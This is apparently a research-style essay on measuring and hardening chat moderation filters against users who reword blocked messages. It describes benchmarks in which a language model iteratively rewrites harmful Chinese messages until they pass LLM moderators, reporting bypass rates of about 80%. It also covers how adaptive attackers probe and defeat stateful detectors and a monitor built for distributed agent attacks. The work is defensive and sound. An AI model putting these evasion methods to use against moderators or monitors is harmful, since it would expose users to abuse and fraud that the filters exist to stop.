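A good result on a fixed set of tests also proves less than a bad one. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing one of their tests shows only that a filter lacks that particular weakness. Newer models do better on the spelling tests, but some make many errors on other tests. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the language model Llama-3 missed only 6% to 8% of the messages in three of the spelling tests, but it wrongly flagged 94% of the messages that quote hatred to condemn it. An operator who looked only at the spelling tests would choose this model without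 seeing those false alarms.

Fixed test sets also become too easy. The language models tested in *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) had an average F1 of 92% on GPT HateCheck, a synthetic set. The researchers' own model scored lower than the others until they trained it on a tenth of the set's messages, and then it caught up. Once a test set is public, a high score may only mean that a developer has trained on similar messages.

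### Testers who see the filter's decisions

In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators wrote messages to trick a hate speech classifier and immediately saw its decision on each one. Other annotators checked the labels. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the messages and repeated the process for four rounds. Accuracy on the HateCheck test suite rose from 60% to 95%, but 27.7% of the new messages in the last round still tricked the classifier.

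The result also depended on who the testers were. When Vidgen and colleagues kept some annotators' messages out of the training data, the model did substantially worse on those messages. It had apparently learned the habits of particular annotators, so an operator who always uses the same testers will overestimate how well the filter works on messages from other people.

A change of technique can undo much of the progress. *Hatemoji* (2021) continued from these four rounds but asked testers to use emoji, which were rare in the model's training data. The share of messages that tricked the model rose by 35 percentage points to over 60%, higher than in the first round. After one round of retraining on emoji, the model became much harder to trick. Progress can be slow even without such a change. In a German project, *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), testers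 tricked the model with 41.3% of their messages in the first round and 31.3% in the fourth.

These percentages again count messages, not how many of the things that testers wanted to say eventually got through.

### Twelve rounds of automatic rewriting

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human testers with a language model that keeps revising its approach. The researchers started with 5,002 Chinese messages from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Users had disguised these messages, the platforms' moderation had missed them, and other users had later reported them. The messages cover pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that leads users elsewhere. The researchers sorted them into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 messages with similar meanings and disguises.

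Each cluster has its own rewriting instructions. In every round, the language model rewrites all the messages in the cluster according to the instructions, and the moderator under test passes or blocks each one. The same language model then compares each rewrite with the original and scores how much of the harmful meaning is left. Finally, it studies the failures and proposes new instructions, which replace the old ones only if they raise the cluster's score:

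score = (b1c1 + b2c2 + … + bncn) / n

Here n is the number of messages, b is 1 if the rewrite passed and 0 if the moderator blocked it, and c is the meaning score, from 0 to 1. A rewrite that passes because nobody can understand it therefore adds nothing. In the final results, a rewrite counts as a bypass if it passed and its meaning score is at least 0.5.

The researchers instructed seven leading language models to act as moderators. The table compares the share of original messages the models missed with the share of rewrites that got past them after 12 rounds.

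| Moderator | Originals missed | Bypassed after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average bypass rate of 62.5%, and pornography was the easiest, at 91.7%.

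Ordinary training on moderation data helped little. Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 messages that a platform's experts had labelled, half of them harmful. The bypass rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model, barely changed for the second (91.2% to 91.4%), and rose from 90.6% to 92.5% for the third. Most of the first model's improvement came from pornography, where the rate fell by almost 20 points, while the rate rose slightly in three of the other four categories. But the 5,000 messages were not retries against these models, so the experiment is not evidence against training a classifier on its own users' retries, as Roblox does.

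### What the 80% means for a live service

The originals had already escaped moderation, so the 38.4% doesn't measure how often these models miss ordinary violations. The benchmark also tested only the models, while a live service might add a keyword filter and normalisation, and could take a user's earlier blocks into account. The instructions for the advertising category told the models to pass a message if the evidence was insufficient, which is reasonable but makes bypasses easier. The benchmark doesn't measure false positives, so it can't show how many innocent messages a stricter policy would have blocked.

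The rewriter also had advantages over most users. It received the moderator's written reasons, while a user in a game may see only hash signs. It could also learn from roughly 260 decisions over the 12 rounds, because an average cluster contains about 22 messages.

The choice of rewriter mattered even more. The main results come from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the researchers chose partly because it refuses less often than the leading models. It succeeded 73.0% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Qwen3-32B as the rewriter, the figure was 39.9%, hardly more than the 37.1% of original messages that Gemini missed. With GPT-5.5 it was 12.3%, because GPT-5.5 refused, wrote something harmless or returned a warning about 79% of the time. An operator who tests a filter with a rewriter that usually refuses will get a reassuringly low figure that doesn't measure how well the filter works.

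A model also checked whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. People reviewed 438 of the rewrites that had passed. To them, 84% of those the model had counted as bypasses still seemed harmful, but so did 77% of those it had rejected. The researchers therefore call their figures a conservative lower bound, which is a slight overstatement. If these proportions hold for the seven leading models, 84% of the 80.3% gives 67%, and the rewrites that the model wrongly rejected could add at most about 15 points. The true figure would then be between 67% and 83%, so it could be below 80.3%, but it would still be far above 38.4%.

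Rewrites developed against one moderator worked less well against another. GPT-5.5 missed 31.7% of the originals and 73.1% of the rewrites developed against it, but only 49% to 53% of a sample developed against Claude or Gemini. Much of what the rewriter had learned was specific to its target, so an operator needs to test the filter the service actually uses.

### Running the test

An operator can run a smaller test on a closed copy of the service, where no other users read the messages. The copy should contain the whole filter, because the keyword filter and the classifier may each stop variants that the other would miss.

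The first step is to choose intents. An intent is what a user wants to get across, apart from its wording, when the filter forbids it, such as a request for a phone number. Past violations and complaints are good sources, and serious harms should be included even if they are rare. The testers get the intents and choose their own words. After each attempt, they should see exactly what a user would see, with no added scores or reasons, so that the test matches the live product. If the live filter masks a word, the testers see hash signs, and if it gives no feedback, they get none.

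A tester who has found a wording that works for one intent will reuse it for the next, which makes later intents look easier than they are. It helps to give each tester the intents in random order, to have several people try each one, and to bring in new testers from time to time. A language model can make many more attempts than people, but someone should read a sample to check that they are serious attempts to get past the filter.

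People then read every message that passed and write down what they think it means. They should not know the intent beforehand, because someone who has just read "ask for a phone number" will tend to see that request even in unclear messages. They should also resemble the service's users, since a 40-year-old employee may not understand a message that any 12-year-old in the game would. If the readers don't understand a message, it doesn't count as a bypass, and the tester keeps trying.

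The test needs a limit on attempts, and this example uses ten. For each intent, the operator records the "attempts to first bypass", which is the number of the first attempt that passed the filter and kept the original meaning. The results below are invented.

| Intent | First bypass | Within 1 | Within 3 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a player's age | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask which school a player attends | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
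| Name an outside app | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insult another player | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give a phone number | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arrange to meet in person | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Ask for a phone number | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Give a home address | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| Ask for a password | None | No | No | No |
| Offer to sell an account | None | No | No | No |
| Share bypassed | | 20% | 50% | 80% |

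The testers made 48 attempts, 28 for the eight intents that got through and 20 for the two that didn't. If every attempt kept its meaning, the filter blocked 40 of the 48, a recall of 83%, yet 80% of the intents eventually got through. The operator can use the lower shares that got through within one and three attempts to start estimating what a retry limit would achieve.

The average number of attempts is a poor summary. It is 3.5 for the eight successful intents. If the operator improves the filter so that nobody can ask for a phone number or give a home address within ten attempts, the average for the remaining six falls to 2.2. The filter then seems easier to beat, although fewer intents get through. The shares avoid this problem because they count the failures too.

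Ten intents are enough to show the arithmetic but not to judge a filter. If they were a random sample of everything users might try, a result of eight out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the true share. With 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

The share can also rise without the testers learning anything from the filter. If every attempt had a 20% chance of success, 49% of intents would get through within three attempts and 89% within ten, which is close to the figures in the table. To measure how much the feedback helps, the operator can ask a second group to write all ten versions before seeing any results. If the second group does as well as the first, changing the feedback message won't help much, and the operator should concentrate on the filter itself.

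Roblox made such comparisons while developing its classifier for personal information. As successive versions neared the maximum score on the test set, their scores became hard to tell apart, so the company tested several of them with the same red-teaming tool and compared their bypass rates.

### Checking ordinary messages too

A filter that blocked everything would pass the retry test, so the operator also has to measure false positives, using the same threshold and lists. This takes a random sample of ordinary messages that people have labelled. The sample must come from the messages users submitted, not from the visible chat, because every message there has already passed the filter and so can't be a false positive.

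The sample also has to be large, because each false positive is rare. If the filter wrongly blocks none of 300 permitted messages, its false-positive rate could still be about 1%. With 3,000 messages and no mistakes, the rate is probably below 0.1%, which on a service with 100,000 permitted messages a day could still mean 100 wrong blocks. (Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n messages without a mistake, the upper limit is about 3/n.)

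Random messages contain few difficult cases, so a separate set of harmless look-alikes is useful as well. For the intents in the table, it might include "meet me at the castle", said about a place in the game, or a high score with as many digits as a phone number. The operator should report the two results separately, because a filter that wrongly blocks 10% of the look-alikes may still block hardly any normal conversation.

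### Why old scores stop being a good guide

Version 1 of Roblox's classifier for personal information had an F1 of 94% on its 2025 test set of more than 47,000 English chat samples, but only 63% on the refreshed 2026 set, where version 2 scored 91%. The drop does not by itself show that players spent a year learning to get around version 1.

Some of them probably did, but the two test sets differ in other ways. By Roblox's figures, version 1 was 11 points worse across all languages than in English. If the refreshed set covers many languages, that alone could explain about a third of the drop. If the people who labelled the refreshed set read whole conversations, some violations may not be detectable from the single user's lines that version 1 received. The share of violations may also have changed.

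The comparison between the versions is fairer, since both were tested on the same messages. According to Roblox, version 2 still does better when it gets only one user's text, so context explains only part of its advantage. Version 2 also scored 89% on a new public benchmark, compared with 65% for version 1. ROOST describes the benchmark as artificial group chats built around evasion techniques. Roblox created both the benchmark and the classifier, and other companies' filters may have more trouble with techniques that Roblox didn't think of.

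Research on hate speech offers better evidence about how time affects classifiers. *HALTT* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which classifiers did much worse on messages written long before or after their training data. In *Hatevolution* (2025), Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models' F1 scores for detecting hateful posts fell over those years. The score of GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell from 76% to 60%.

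However, much of this decline may come from a drop in the share of hateful posts in the data rather than from changes in language. That share fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022, judging by the scores of one of the smaller models, which never identified a hateful post. Such a drop lowers F1 even if a model's error rates stay the same. With its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o would have scored about 63% on the 2022 posts, so the changing mix accounts for most of its decline. The same calculation suggests that it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years and that its false-positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%.

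A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a recently coined expression and the other used an older equivalent. Six of the 20 models gave the two sentences different decisions in more than 10% of the pairs. New words can therefore change a filter's decision even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also found that a model's rank on HateCheck did not predict its rank on the Reddit posts. The correlation was slightly negative, but with only 20 models it can't be distinguished from zero. The models included one from each of the four rounds of the project by Vidgen and colleagues. The later rounds had brought large gains on HateCheck, but on the Reddit posts the fourth-round model (59%) did no better than the first-round model (60%).

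To find out whether a filter is becoming less effective over time, an operator can label a new random sample of submitted messages every month, using the same rules, languages and threshold each time. The operator should track recall and the false-positive rate rather than F1. If recall falls, reading the missed messages will show whether users have found new variants or are talking about something new, such as an app that didn't exist when the classifier was trained. Old test sets are still worth keeping. If a filter suddenly does worse on last year's messages, an update probably caused the drop, since those messages haven't changed.

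## Detecting repeated attempts and limiting them

In a test, the operator knows what each tester wants to say, but on a live service the operator has to work out who is probing from only the logged messages and the filter's decisions. Three patterns suggest probing: a user soon follows a blocked message with another of similar spelling or meaning, a series of blocked messages ends with one that passes, or one account shows either pattern in several rooms.

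A simple rule for the first pattern compares each message with the same player's most recent blocked message. It flags the new message if it arrives within 60 seconds and is at least 70% similar, where

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer message.

The length counts spaces as well as letters. In this invented log, the filter ignores spaces when it searches for the chat app Startalk.

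| Player | Time | Message | Result | Time since last block | Similarity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00:00 | add me on startalk | Block | | | |
| A | 12:00:09 | add me on st4rtalk | Block | 9 s | 94% | Yes |
| A | 12:00:21 | add me on the rocket app | Pass | 12 s | 54% | No |
| B | 12:00:30 | when is the star talk | Block | | | |
| B | 12:00:41 | when is the star show | Pass | 11 s | 81% | Yes |
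| C | 12:00:50 | add me on startalk | Block | | | |
| C | 12:06:10 | add me on startolk | Pass | 320 s | 94% | No |

The rule catches player A's second attempt but not the third, which got through. It misses player C, who waited five minutes. It also flags player B, who replaced a word after the filter wrongly blocked a question about when the planetarium's talk begins.

A longer window would catch C, and a cutoff of 50% would catch the rocket. But that cutoff would also flag a player who gave up on Startalk and typed "add me to the team", because that message is exactly 50% similar to the blocked one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) treats this trade-off between catching more attempts and wrongly flagging more messages as built into any defence that uses a similarity cutoff.

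Software can also compare meanings by using an embedding model, which converts messages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. This helps detect paraphrases, though the model may not connect a rocket with Startalk unless it has learned what the logo looks like. Comparing meanings doesn't help player B, whose two questions mean nearly the same thing.

A rule that waits for two or three related blocks before a pass would not catch Player B, but it would also miss many people who really are evading the filter. In the Roblox examples of evasion that Kaushik and colleagues published, the filter masked at most two of a user's messages in any one exchange. The player who wanted to name a chat app had two masked lines, one of which was the complaint about the hash signs. The abbreviation passed the filter, so it would not count towards a run of blocks.

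These extracts mostly show successful evasion, but every user in that part of the study had at least seven masked messages across all the recordings. An account's total blocks across rooms may be much more informative than one or two blocks in a single room. Kaushik and colleagues suggest sharing this history between games, so that someone blocked in one would face stricter moderation in the next. Creators of Roblox games have asked the company for this kind of help.

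Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend that services built on language models look for similar signs: sessions in which successive requests differ by only a few characters, and users who repeatedly come close to a limit without exceeding it. The second sign becomes useful once a service has a retry limit. A player who always stops after two blocks, when a third would bring a time-out, has probably learned the limit. The paper doesn't measure how often these signs are right.

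### Comparing new messages with stored ones

Security researchers call this approach stateful detection, because the system remembers earlier queries and compares new ones with them. Most of the research is about protecting image classifiers. An attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for people to notice. To find an alteration that works, the attacker usually has to submit thousands of nearly identical pictures.

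In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of each account's pictures. The system compresses each stored picture to save space and reduce the risk to users' privacy. For every new picture, it finds the 50 most similar ones in the history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the system cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

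They measured success by how many accounts an attacker would use up. The ordinary attacks they tried needed more than 200, and the most effective attack designed to avoid detection still needed 97. These figures don't apply to chat, because someone probing a chat filter may need only four messages, and this system can't raise an alarm until it has 50 for comparison.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster detector that caught most kinds of attack within two to six queries. It cuts a picture into short overlapping segments, converts each segment into a code, and keeps 50 of the codes as the picture's fingerprint. If a new picture's fingerprint shares more than a set number of codes with a stored one, the system rejects the picture. All accounts share one store, so opening a new account doesn't help the attacker.

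Fingerprints like these were already used to find plagiarism and spam in text, but Li and colleagues left language classifiers to future work. Chat lines are hard to fingerprint because they are short. If the segments are three letters long, "startalk" has six of them, and replacing the first "a" with a 4 changes three, which is half the fingerprint. A slightly altered photograph keeps nearly all of its fingerprint.

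Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then defeated four of these defences, including the two above, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Adaptive attackers, who adjust to the defence as they go, raised their success rate from almost 0% against the best defence to almost 100% against all four. They did it by probing the detector itself. Each rejection or ban reveals something about how similar queries must be to trigger the detector, so the attacker can keep new queries just different enough to avoid it. If an operator adds a rule against probing, users can probe that rule too.

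Delaying the penalty makes that boundary harder to find. Chen and colleagues considered cancelling an account only when its number of queries reached the next power of two, which hides which query triggered detection. But an attacker detected at the 65th query could make 63 more. A chat operator can avoid most of this harm by blocking the message immediately and delaying only the time-out or suspension.

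Feng and colleagues' success rates also come from images. An image attacker has to keep the picture almost unchanged, which helps a similarity detector recognise repeated attempts, whereas a player only has to preserve the meaning and can switch from the app's name to its logo in one step. I expect a rule based on spelling to be easier to evade than these image detectors, at least for players who know it exists.

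Similar queries can also cause false alarms when nobody is reacting to the filter. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries can be unexpectedly alike, so comparing them one pair at a time is unreliable. A surveillance camera, for example, produces nearly identical pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore add a check after their system finds a group of similar queries. It tests whether the classifier's successive scores are correlated over time, because an attacker, unlike a camera, chooses each query in response to the last result.

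In experiments on images, the system detected all the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 42% for another leading method. It also withstood the adaptive attack that Feng and colleagues devised.

A chat classifier might produce a similar pattern. If a player's messages score 0.93, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.68 against a threshold of 0.7, the player is probably reacting to the blocks. But someone rewording a harmless message that was blocked may produce the same falling scores, so the check can separate retries from coincidence without showing why someone is retrying.

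### Looking across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to text in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They wanted to catch people who split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks and use several accounts to give them to AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves.

One system uses a model to score how suspicious each request is. It then groups the request with earlier ones of similar meaning, regardless of who sent them. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of the traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

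The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Their system caught 65.8% of the attacks, while a monitor that checked each conversation alone caught 55%. Both wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, which would be 1,470 conversations a day on a service with 100,000 harmless ones. The system's advantage narrows when harmless traffic is very large, as it usually is in a game chat.

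Six people with full knowledge of how the system worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They made over 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They kept reusing variants after switching accounts, which helped the system catch them. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

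The exercise also showed that rewording the same task could spread an attack over several groups and delay its review, and that ambiguous requests caused false alarms when they stayed in a group too long. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related groups and removing duplicates.

The operator of a game chat would also need to allow for large groups of similar messages that are harmless, such as 300 players asking when the star talk begins. The operator can reduce such cases by grouping only messages that followed a block. But if the filter wrongly blocks the question, all 300 players may reword it, so a large group of similar retries is also a reason to check the filter for a mistake.

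### What a cap on attempts achieves

If each variant has the same independent chance p of getting through, the chance of at least one bypass in n attempts is

P(bypass within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one bypass is 14% in three attempts, 40% in ten and 64% in 20. A cap of three attempts would then prevent more than three quarters of the bypasses that users would achieve in 20.

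Real attempts are not independent. If the filter always gives the same text the same result, resending a blocked message does not raise the chance of success. Players also differ in skill, and the same player gets better by seeing which messages are blocked. The table shows how much this matters, using invented cases in which 5% of players succeed at the first attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | Within 1 | Within 3 | Within 20 |
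|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for everyone, every time | 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 50% for one player in ten, none for the rest | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 5%, then 10%, then 20% from the third attempt on | 5% | 32% | 98% |

In the second case a cap makes little difference, because the skilled players succeed quickly and the others never do. In the third case a cap prevents about two thirds of the bypasses, but almost one player in three still succeeds before reaching it. A test that allows only one attempt can't distinguish the three cases, so an operator needs the shares from a retry test like the one described earlier before choosing a cap.

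Players also remember what they learned after the daily count resets. A cap of three attempts a day allows 21 in a week, which by the simple formula gives a 66% chance of success. Once a variant succeeds, the player can reuse it on the first attempt every day until the filter changes. So a cap delays the first bypass but does little to prevent later ones. To stop those, the operator has to find the variant and block it.

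### Choosing a control

| Control | Effect on someone who is probing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One edit per message | Ends the attempts to repair that message | The user can type the same request as a new message |
| Growing delays | Make each further attempt slower | A warning or reply may arrive too late |
| Time-out | Stops all messages for a set period | Also stops permitted messages |
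| Strikes | Add up violations over weeks | Also add up the filter's mistakes |
| Suspension | Removes the account | The user may open another, and a mistake does the most harm |
| Closer review | Makes later attempts less likely to pass | Costs more and delays messages |

ADL's *Posting Content and Comments*, a guide for designers, recommends giving people one chance to revise a comment (as OpenWeb does), making them wait before the next attempt, and suspending those who repeatedly try to trick the system. It reports no measured effect for any of the three.

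Growing delays are attractive because they hold up an honest user only briefly at first. If a player has to wait ten seconds after the first block and the wait doubles after each further block, three attempts require 30 seconds of waiting, ten require 85 minutes, and 20 require about 61 days.

The rule for resetting the delay can undo the effect of increasing it. If the delay returns to ten seconds after an hour without a block, a player can make seven attempts in about ten minutes, pause for an hour and begin again, which allows roughly 140 attempts a day. Reducing the delay by one step for each day without a block is safer.

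The operator must also decide which messages to delay. If the delay covers only messages similar to the blocked one, player B can keep chatting, but player A can send the description of the rocket immediately. If it covers all messages, it holds up both players, as well as the player who needs to warn a friend about a monster. For mild rules, such as the one against swearing, I would delay only similar messages.

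Suspending accounts should be the last resort. Li and colleagues chose to reject suspicious queries rather than ban accounts, because a wrong rejection does little harm and a determined attacker will open another account. Rejection alone is enough for their system because it detects most of an attack's queries, but a chat filter that misses one variant in 20 also needs some other limit.

Closer review improves the decision itself. Human moderators could also help the slower models that Kaushik and colleagues would reserve for often-blocked users. How soon the review should start depends on the rule. If an adult may be asking a child for an address, it should start after the first block, because even a cap of three allows too many attempts. For swearing, the operator can wait for several blocks.

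Kaushik and colleagues suspect that players lose faith in reporting abuse when they see someone keep sending abusive messages after the filter has masked earlier ones. A visible time-out may help by showing players that repeated abuse has consequences.

The counter also needs testing. Wikipedia's edit filter can delay a penalty until a user has triggered a rule several times within a set period. According to Wikimedia's *AbuseFilter's throttle feature seems to trigger at first edit instead of third* (2015), one such rule caught an IP address's first edit in months, or ever. In 2018, a volunteer reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that a filter set to allow two actions had blocked a user at the first. Recording the count next to each penalty makes such faults easier to find.

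### Honest retries, new accounts and shared discoveries

The most serious objection to these controls is that they punish people for the filter's mistakes. A player who sends 62 messages a day, the Roblox average calculated earlier, sends 1,860 in 30 days. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of permitted messages, and its mistakes are independent, players who never break a rule can expect an average of 1.86 wrong blocks each in that time. A rule of three strikes a month would penalise about 29% of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would penalise about one in 1,000.

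An operator should therefore give a strike only when a person or a separate check has confirmed the violation. Unconfirmed blocks can still lead to a short delay or a closer review. If the review shows that the original message was harmless, as with player B, the operator should reset the count, correct the filter so that it wrongly blocks fewer messages, and release the original message if it is still useful.

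New accounts are a bigger problem for chat than for image classifiers. At three attempts per account, a player needs seven accounts to make 20 attempts. Chen and colleagues assume that creating each account requires something from the attacker, such as a phone number or a fee. Feng and colleagues reply that fake accounts are so cheap that defences based on single accounts are easy to defeat. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also relies on users having stable accounts, but acknowledges that attackers may rotate them.

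The operator can make accounts harder to get or allow new accounts fewer retries, but both measures also burden genuine newcomers. Comparing messages across accounts avoids this burden. If a new account's first message closely resembles a variant that reviewers have confirmed as a violation, the filter can block it without knowing who sent it. This works when people reuse their variants, as Brown and colleagues' testers did, but not when someone returns with a new description.

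A cap is weakest against groups. Ten friends with three attempts each have 30 between them, which by the simple formula gives a 79% chance that at least one succeeds. The others can then copy the wording, and no rule based on retries will flag them. Once reviewers confirm a bypass, the operator can search recent messages for the same wording to see how far it has spread, then block it for everyone. The time between the first bypass and the correction is the useful measure, because delaying the discovery by an afternoon achieves very little if the correction takes a month.

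None of these studies measures the effect of a retry limit by itself. Roblox's trial combined time-outs with notices, so its results don't show the effect of either one alone. The image experiments cover attacks by programs that make thousands of queries, and the 14% and 64% figures were calculated, not measured.

An operator could compare caps on repeated attempts by giving some groups of players a cap of three and others a cap of ten, with the same filter and feedback messages. Everyone in a group should have the same cap, because friends with different caps would share what they learned. Reviewers who don't know which cap applied would then read a sample of blocked messages, along with what each player sent over the following week. They would count how many forbidden requests eventually got through and how many harmless messages players gave up on sending.

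## Choosing what to tell a blocked user

When the filter wrongly blocks player B's question "when is the star talk", the game could respond with "Message not sent", "You can't name other chat apps here" or "Please remove the words 'star talk'". The first gives B no reason for the block. The second is confusing because B never mentioned an app, but it suggests that the filter made a mistake. After the third, B can reword the question to ask about the "star show". The third is also the most useful to player A, who tried to get "st4rtalk" past the filter and now knows for certain which word to disguise better.

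A feedback message that helps honest users comply usually also helps hostile users get around the filter, so the operator has to weigh the two effects. Suppose the filter blocks 1,000 users, of whom 900 would be happy with a permitted wording and 100 want to break the rule. With "Message not sent", 450 of the 900 find a permitted wording and 20 of the 100 find a bypass. If the message names the blocked word, the numbers rise to 720 and 30. Naming the word therefore lets 270 more honest users say what they wanted and 10 more hostile users bypass the filter. That is a good trade for a rule against swearing but not for a rule against adults asking children for their addresses.

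These numbers are invented. Real ones are hard to find because most experiments with feedback messages count how many later messages the filter or the moderators remove, and that count excludes successful bypasses.

### Asking users to think again

*OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*, by Simon, describes a 2020 experiment with gentle feedback by OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites. The experiment covered about 400,000 comments by 50,000 users on sites such as AOL, Newsweek and Sky Sports. Google's Perspective classifier and OpenWeb's own software checked each comment. If they found it risky, a message asked the user to take another look. The user could post the comment unchanged and accept the outcome, or edit it once, a limit meant to discourage people from gaming the system.

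The company then extended the feature to 41 publishers. Lang reports in *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”* that 1.9 million comments triggered a prompt in January 2021.

| What users did after the prompt | 2020 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the comment | 34% | 33% |
| Posted it unchanged | 36% | 30% |
| Reposted it to test the system | 18% | 16% |
| Left | 12% | 21% |
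| Share of edits that became permissible | 54% | 58% |
| Permissible edits as a share of all prompts | 18% | 19% |

"Permissible" includes comments that were sent to a human moderator instead of being rejected immediately, so fewer than 18% may actually have appeared. A limit of one edit also achieves little by itself, because users who reposted got around it by reloading the page or posting the same comment as a reply to somebody else.

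Some edits only disguised the offensive word. OpenWeb's staff read several hundred randomly chosen edits and sorted them by type. In one edit, the user had kept a shortened swear word but put spaces between its letters. According to OpenWeb's press release *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020), 45% of those who edited removed or replaced the offensive part, and 8% rewrote the whole comment. The release gives no figure for disguises.

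The Jakarta Post's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?* (2020) reports that 25.8% of users tried to trick the system, but doesn't make clear what the figure is a share of. It can hardly be a share of all the users who saw a prompt, because only 34% of them edited anything, and 53% of the edits were removals, replacements or complete rewrites. That leaves 16% of prompted users for every other kind of edit. The 25.8% is almost certainly a share of the edits, or about 9% of all prompted users.

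Between about 10% and 18% of prompted users made their comment acceptable without a disguise, depending on how many of the disguises worked, which is unknown. The figure is 18% if none worked and about 10% if all did, in which case disguises made up almost half of the permissible edits.

Other users edited the wrong part of the comment and left the offensive word in. Simon thinks they probably didn't understand what was wrong. The prompts were unclear, and one read "Some members of the community may find your comment offensive. Try again?" A user who gets that message has to guess what to change, and "Try again?" practically invites them to probe the filter. Simon reports that clearer feedback with a definite request made users 10% to 20% more likely to act on it, but acting on it could presumably include disguising the word.

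OpenWeb also compared users who received prompts with a control group that didn't. The system approved a 2% to 4% higher share of the comments submitted by users who received prompts. This measures the effect better than the 34% does, because some people would have had second thoughts without a prompt. However, OpenWeb sells the feature, and it reported these results itself, without margins of error.

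The clearest change by January 2021 was that more people left. Lang credits the prompts with putting off trolls, spammers and people having a bad day. But some who left may have written harmless comments that triggered a prompt. The 41 publishers also had different readers from the first few publishers. Lang acknowledges that interpreting the results would take user surveys and a closer look at the edits.

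Twitter's results with a similar prompt were weaker. Gizmodo reports that when Twitter asked users to reconsider a tweet, they sent it unchanged 69 times out of 100, cancelled it nine times and revised it 22 times. Only eight of those 22 revisions were less offensive than the original. Some users just replaced a swear word with an emoji. But 20% fewer users posted five or more offensive tweets during the experiment, so the prompt may have affected people who at first ignored it.

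On both services, users could still post their original words. When a game blocks a message, a player who would have clicked "post anyway" has to reword it or give up. Developers of such a game should therefore expect more probing than OpenWeb saw, although they can't estimate how much more from these figures.

No one will be able to repeat the experiment with the same classifier after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, closes the service. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and rules out direct help with moving to another one. Researchers who measured toxicity with Perspective are also losing it, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for measurement in their field. An operator who used Perspective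 to trigger prompts will have to set new thresholds. The share of users who edit may also change, because another classifier will prompt different people about different comments.

### Telling the author or hiding the message silently

An operator can keep users from learning about a filter by not telling them when it has acted. Facebook has used both silent filtering and warnings. Its software scores comments for threats and incitement to violence. Above one threshold, it hides a comment from anyone who keeps the default settings. Above a higher one, it deletes the comment and warns the author.

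*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses these thresholds as a natural experiment. Comments that score just above and just below a threshold are very similar, but the software treats them differently. If the people who wrote them then behave differently, the treatment is the likely cause. The researchers applied this method to 412 million comments that American adults wrote in the summer of 2022.

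After a deletion and a warning, commenters had fewer comments hidden or deleted in the following weeks. They also posted less at first, but later returned to roughly their old rate while still breaking fewer rules. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on how often they posted or broke the rules.

The warning did not necessarily make the difference, because the two treatments also differed in other ways. Deleted comments had higher scores, nobody could see them any more, and authors with a recent violation also received a one-day suspension. Facebook's own systems identified the later violations, so an author who had learned to disguise threats would count as reformed. In threads of up to 20 comments, the other participants also broke the rules less after a deletion. Disguise is a less likely explanation for that result, because they had received no warning and saw no sign that anything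 was missing. Part of the benefit probably came from removing the provocation.

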